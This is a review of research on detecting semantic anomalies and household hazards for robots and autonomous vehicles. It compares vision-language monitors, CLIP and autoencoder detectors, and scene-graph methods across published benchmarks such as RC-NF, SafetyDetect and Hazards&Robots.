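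Most recent work on semantic anomalies on the road uses models that answer in words. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) uses real driving images and prompts a vision-language model to check a scene for consistency layer by layer. The model's detection rate was 18.5 percentage points higher than with simpler prompts. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes explicit constraints, such as that the state of a traffic light must make sense for the junction. A traffic light carried on a moving truck has no junction to control, so such a constraint could catch it without a stored image of a truck.

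Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, question whether an odd scene should count as an anomaly. They generated videos of scenes such as a stop sign on a billboard and traffic signals carried as cargo, with one version of each in which the car reacted sensibly and one in which it didn't. In the billboard scene, the car should drive past the pictured sign, so braking for it is the anomaly. A detector that measured only how unusual the scene looked would give both versions similar scores.

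Their monitor predicts what the car should do from only the early part of the video, then compares that prediction with the car's actual movement. It classified 83.0% of 235 clips correctly, compared with 74.5% when the same model assessed the video in one step. A variant with hand-marked decision times detected 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. A robot that ignores a towel on a lit hob would make the second kind of mistake. The variant took about 47 seconds per clip on a powerful graphics card, which is far too slow to prevent a road accident but perhaps fast enough for some kitchen dangers.

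Adejumo and colleagues didn't test an embedding-based detector, so their videos don't show whether a CLIP memory would flag a stop sign on a billboard as new if the memory already contained the same billboard with a different picture.

*PATCH* (2026), a study of real robot arms, comes closer to the missing control because it reports false alarms separately for undisturbed work, irrelevant changes to the scene and brief obstructions. A monitor that grouped embeddings of the whole view detected most of the events that mattered, but also reacted often to the irrelevant changes and brief obstructions. The study attributes the monitor's alarms to overall visual change, much as Sinha and colleagues did for CLIP on unfamiliar roads.

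## Tabletop and household studies

There seems to be no published test of a CLIP detector on rearranged household objects that uses harmless rearrangements as controls. The closest studies put an extra object on a table, monitor a robot arm for mistakes, or give a language model a written description of a home. One embedding-based monitor usually reacted when something blocked its view or an object disappeared, but it did not detect that a familiar object had moved. Language models found most household hazards, provided the text stated where each object was.

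### An extra object on the table

Alongside their driving scenes, Elhafsi and colleagues simulated a robot arm that puts coloured blocks into bowls. The arm's controller, CLIPort, had learned this and many other tabletop tasks from demonstrations. In the ordinary version, the table held two blocks of one colour and two bowls of another.

The team made two altered versions by adding a household object. In one, the object, such as a honey dipper, looked nothing like the blocks or bowls. In the other, the object resembled them, as when a spatula with a square purple head was added to a table with purple blocks. The team ran 250 episodes of each version and compared human judgement with a language model and an autoencoder.

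| Judge | Look-alike object flagged | Neutral object flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 0% |
| Language model | 86% | 16% |
| Autoencoder | 51% | 24% |

The autoencoder was trained on images of CLIPort's training tasks and raised an alarm when it could not reconstruct a new image closely enough. It compares pixels rather than CLIP embeddings, so its results are only weak evidence about CLIP.

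Elhafsi and colleagues suggest that the look-alike scenes resembled normal ones too closely for such a detector to distinguish them. The results for neutral objects don't fit this explanation well, because those objects looked less like the blocks and bowls yet set off fewer than half as many alarms. Some other property of the look-alikes, perhaps their colour or size, may have made them harder to reconstruct. The comparison also lacks an alarm rate for tables with no added object.

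The language model had an easier task because it received a description based on the simulator's own records and was prompted to compare the added object's shape and colour with those of the blocks and bowls. Even so, it missed a light brown fedora beside an orange bowl because it treated the two colours as different.

CLIPort had been exposed to many of the added objects in other tasks, so a spatula could be familiar while its presence among the blocks was new. The objects already on the table were not rearranged, so a detector that registered only which objects were present could, in principle, flag every altered scene. It would then disagree with the human judge, who flagged only objects that might confuse the robot. The honey dipper is as new to this table as the spatula, so a perfect novelty detector would score 100% in both columns.

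### Comparing a robot's view with normal runs

Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues tested a memory-based detector on real robot arms in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025). They collected 3,700 wrist-camera images of an arm reaching for a door handle, then used the DINO method to train an image network further on these images. The network detected anomalies less well without this extra training, which suggests that unmodified CLIP may also perform worse.

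The detector caught 82.3% of 96 abnormal images, and 73.8% of its alarms were correct. It must therefore have flagged 79 abnormal images and 28 of the 371 normal ones, a false positive rate of about 7.5%. Because the detector processes 15 images a second, that rate would average about one false alarm a second, though probably in clusters. Many of the false alarms came from images blurred by the robot's own movement.

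The team then applied the method to a second robot arm, which had to put an apple-like ball into a bowl. An alarm made this arm pause, shift slightly or start again. The study doesn't give separate detection rates for each kind of anomaly, but it describes some of the outcomes.

| Anomaly | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hand or object hides the door handle | New object in view | Detector caught a hand in the published example |
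| Arm leaves its usual path | New viewpoint | No separate result |
| Gripper hits the door handle | New contact between familiar things | Detector missed it in the published example |
| Something covers the camera or bowl | Blocked view | Recovery usually started |
| Bowl disappears | Familiar object missing | Recovery usually started |
| Bowl is upside down | New state | Recovery usually started |
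| Bowl moves as the arm approaches | Familiar object displaced | Recovery did not start |

The upside-down bowl is the most encouraging case, because the object was familiar and only its state had changed. However, false alarms could also start the recovery, the bowl anomalies had only 25 trials in total, and the wrist camera had a close view of the bowl.

The missed cases are more like the towel on the hob. A gripper hitting a handle looks much like a gripper reaching it correctly, and a bowl that has slid a few centimetres still looks like a bowl on a table. The blur results also fit this explanation. When the robot moved, the whole image blurred and the detector often raised a false alarm, but when only the bowl moved, most of the image stayed sharp and the detector raised no alarm.

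### An object in the wrong compartment

*RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) isolates a placement error more clearly in a simulated test. A robot is supposed to put a book in the back compartment of a desk caddy, but at some point it heads for the front, left or right compartment instead. The book, caddy and robot are all familiar. In two other anomalies, the gripper stays open when it should close, or an object slips out of it.

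The table gives the AUROC for each. FailDetect learns what successful runs look like from image features and the robot's joint and gripper positions. It is the closest of these monitors to an embedding-based detector, but a camera-only detector would not have the position data.

| Monitor | Gripper stays open | Object slips | Wrong compartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailDetect | 78.8% | 66.7% | 65.6% |
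| GPT-5 | 91.4% | 89.4% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 86.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 87.5% | 85.5% | 52.9% |
| RC-NF | 93.1% | 92.0% | 96.8% |

The three general-purpose models noticed most gripper problems but did no better than chance at detecting the wrong compartment. This may be partly because the test labels images as abnormal from the moment the arm heads the wrong way, when even a person might not yet see the mistake. The models also used a prompt that other researchers wrote for judging a robot's progress. All three models date from 2025, and current models may do better.

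RC-NF, the team's own monitor, mostly ignores what objects look like. It works in three steps:

1. A segmentation program outlines the relevant objects in each video frame.
2. RC-NF samples points inside the outlines and records their coordinates over a short period.
3. A model trained only on successful runs estimates how likely those coordinates are, given the task and the robot's position. A low probability raises the alarm.

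One part of RC-NF treats the points from all the objects as a single shape, so the shape changes when one object moves relative to another. When Zhou and colleagues removed this part, the AUROC for detecting objects placed in the wrong compartment fell from 96.8% to 10.2%. This is far below chance, which means the monitor rated most wrong placements as more normal than correct ones. Removing information about the task instead lowered the AUROC to 81.4%.

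RC-NF also reacted to a new state in a demonstration with a real robot. The robot was carrying a ball to an open drawer when the drawer closed, and the anomaly score rose sharply enough to stop the robot.

These results suggest that coordinates are a better basis than image features for detecting a misplaced object. But RC-NF learned from 50 demonstrations of each simulated task, and every demonstration put the book in the same compartment. A family doesn't keep a towel in one fixed place, so a kitchen version would need some other way to learn that a towel is acceptable on a chair but not on a lit hob.

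### Using the robot's own features

A monitor can also take its embeddings from the network that controls the robot. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does this with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It measures the Mahalanobis distance between the network's last-layer features and those from normal runs, and checks whether successive planned movements are consistent. These controllers start from random noise each time they plan a movement, so the method holds this noise constant to keep the features comparable. On real and simulated tasks, it often outperformed monitors that require much more computation, and it needed no examples of failure.

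A network that controls a robot has to represent where a cup is to pick it up, so its features may respond to arrangement more strongly than CLIP's do. However, they may respond mainly to what matters for the robot's current job. While the robot empties the dishwasher, for example, they may not respond to a towel smouldering on the hob behind it.

*RoboVAD* (2026) allows a more careful test of such monitors. It contains 1,078 videos of robot arms with five categories of anomaly, and some of its tests use categories that were absent from training. It calculates AUROC both over the pooled frames of all videos and within each video, averaging the within-video results. The within-video figure is closer to a matched control because the room and most of the objects stay the same. A detector can't improve it by giving high scores to a whole video with unusual lighting.

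### Treating every object as an anomaly

Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (2026), in *Identifying the Unknown*, use anomaly detection to find objects that a robot has never seen. To train their system, AnomNOVIC, they pasted pictures of objects onto 7,500 images of the robot's table with nothing new on it, and taught an autoencoder to rebuild the table without the pasted objects. When a real object is on the table, the autoencoder leaves it out of the rebuilt image, and the difference between the original and rebuilt images shows where the object is. A second network, built on CLIP, then names it.

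AnomNOVIC located and correctly named up to 82.6% of the objects in a test with 48 unusual items, such as a karabiner and an audio amplifier, compared with 14.2% for the best competing system. But it uses CLIP only to name the objects. An autoencoder detects the anomalies, and it responds the same way to a cup in the middle of the table as to a cup about to fall off the edge.

The method might still detect a misplaced towel if the training images showed the towel only on its rail. The autoencoder could then learn to reconstruct the towel there and remove it everywhere else. It would flag the towel on the hob, but also on a chair. Allgeuer and colleagues trained one version with some known objects on the table, but their tests used added objects, not known ones that had moved.

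### Household hazards in writing

*Don't forget to put the milk back!* (Mullen, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) presents SafetyDetect, a dataset of the kinds of problem a household robot should notice. It contains 1,000 simulated scenes set in seven homes, and each scene has up to five hazards. The team chose 13 classes of hazard using accident statistics and suggestions from prospective users. The table groups these classes by what has changed.

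| Change | Hazards | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Object in the wrong place | Chilled food left out; tripping and choking hazards; sharp objects, cleaning products and medication within a child's reach | 1,204 |
| Object in the wrong state | Stove on, candle lit, front door open, fridge open | 762 |
| Damage or decay | Broken items, expired produce | 413 |
| New substance | Spills | 195 |

About three-quarters of the hazards thus involve an ordinary object in the wrong place or state, rather than an unknown object.

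The team's method takes a scene graph, a record of the objects and the relations between them, directly from the simulator and doesn't use images of the simulated homes. It turns the graph into short phrases stating which room each object is in and what it is resting on, such as medication on the living-room floor. GPT-4 then labels each phrase as normal, unsafe, unsanitary or unsafe for children.

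Mullen and colleagues also gave the language model less structured information. All the versions in this table included worked examples and the same four labels.

| Information about the scene | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| List of objects | 12.4% |
| General description | 21.5% |
| Relations between objects | 94.0% |
| Relations, with reasoning in the examples | 96.0% |

A list of object names is enough to detect rotten fruit or a spill, but not to distinguish milk in the fridge from milk on the counter. Adding the relations between the objects raised the detection rate from 12.4% to 94.0%. Detectors that embed a general description of the scene may also miss differences in where objects are.

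How the model used the relations also mattered. It found only 38.8% of the hazards when it had to pick them out directly, without labelling every relation.

SafetyDetect therefore shows that a written list of relations contains enough information to find most of these hazards, but not that an image embedding does. The simulator supplied the relations, and probably the states too. The phrases Mullen and colleagues describe cover only rooms and supporting surfaces, so the name of a lit stove presumably had to indicate that it was lit. Recognising that state from a photograph is a separate problem, and CLIP often fails at it.

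In a smaller test with real images, a wheeled robot photographed a room containing one to three hazards, and another program built the scene graph from the pictures. The method found 82.7% of the hazards over 20 trials. The graph-building program often missed spills and couldn't tell rotten produce from fresh, but it recorded obstructions better than the simulator did. The simulator's graph describes a box on the living-room floor the same way whether the box is in a corner or blocking the doorway.

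Neither test measured how often the method raises false alarms. Mullen and colleagues noticed few, but the simulated homes contained accidental oddities that GPT-4 also flagged, which made false alarms hard to count.

GPT-4 also performs a different task from a novelty detector, because it has no memory of the home and classifies each relation using general knowledge. If a family leaves the milk out every morning, GPT-4 should flag it every time, while a memory-based detector would eventually stop flagging it. A clean towel on a chair where nobody has put one before is new but harmless, so a sensitive memory-based detector should flag it even though GPT-4 should not.

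### Hazards that a language model invented

*Hazards in Daily Life?* (Song, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) presents AnomalyGen, which uses language models to both create hazards and find them. Several copies of a model take roles such as homemaker or safety adviser and build on each other's suggestions. AnomalyGen turns the ideas into 3D scenes, then gives GPT-4 a written description of each scene, including the objects' coordinates, without telling it what the hazard is.

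GPT-4's first suggestion matched the intended problem in 76% of 111 scenes, and one of its first three matched in 82%. Everyday clutter caused most of the errors. Some mismatches were reasonable, such as throwing away a pill found on the floor when the intended solution was to put it on a table. The results may still overstate performance in real homes, because hazards invented by a language model are probably easy for a language model to recognise.

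To measure how varied their scenes were, Song and colleagues also calculated the average similarity between the scenes' image embeddings. It was 0.805 with CLIP and 0.315 with a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Since scenes with different hazards and different objects have an average similarity of about 0.8 in CLIP, moving one towel within a single kitchen probably leaves the similarity very close to 1, and a change in light could easily hide the difference.

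### CLIP embeddings from a patrolling robot

The closest available dataset for a real test of whether these detectors notice new combinations of household objects is *Hazards&Robots* (Mantegazza, Xhyra and colleagues, 2023), which was recorded in a university building. It contains 324,408 images, each with a CLIP embedding, from more than 550 runs of a small wheeled robot along corridors. The images cover 20 kinds of anomaly, but the paper gives no detection results.

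Most of the anomalies are new objects or substances, people, or faults with the robot. The clearest example of a familiar thing in a new state is an open door in a corridor where doors should be closed. Open doors account for 561 of the 84,576 abnormal test images, or 0.7%, so if AUROC on doors fell from 100% to 50%, the overall AUROC would fall by only a third of a percentage point.

An earlier study of the same kind of corridor patrol did test detectors, though not with CLIP. Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022), in *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*, used an autoencoder to compress each image into a vector of 128 numbers, then estimated how common that vector was among normal images. This gave an AUROC of 73% across 16 kinds of anomaly. Showing the detector examples of anomalies during training raised it to 80%. The examples helped most with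 the kinds of anomaly they showed and only a little with others, so examples of open doors probably wouldn't help a detector much to notice a misplaced towel. The study doesn't report a separate score for doors.

Anyone could calculate that score for CLIP from the published embeddings by storing the normal training images and checking how often open doors score higher than normal test images. A good result would still need a control, because an open door also reveals a new room and lets in different light. One possible control is a closed door with a large new poster on it. Nobody seems to have published such a score for the towel on the hob, even without a control.
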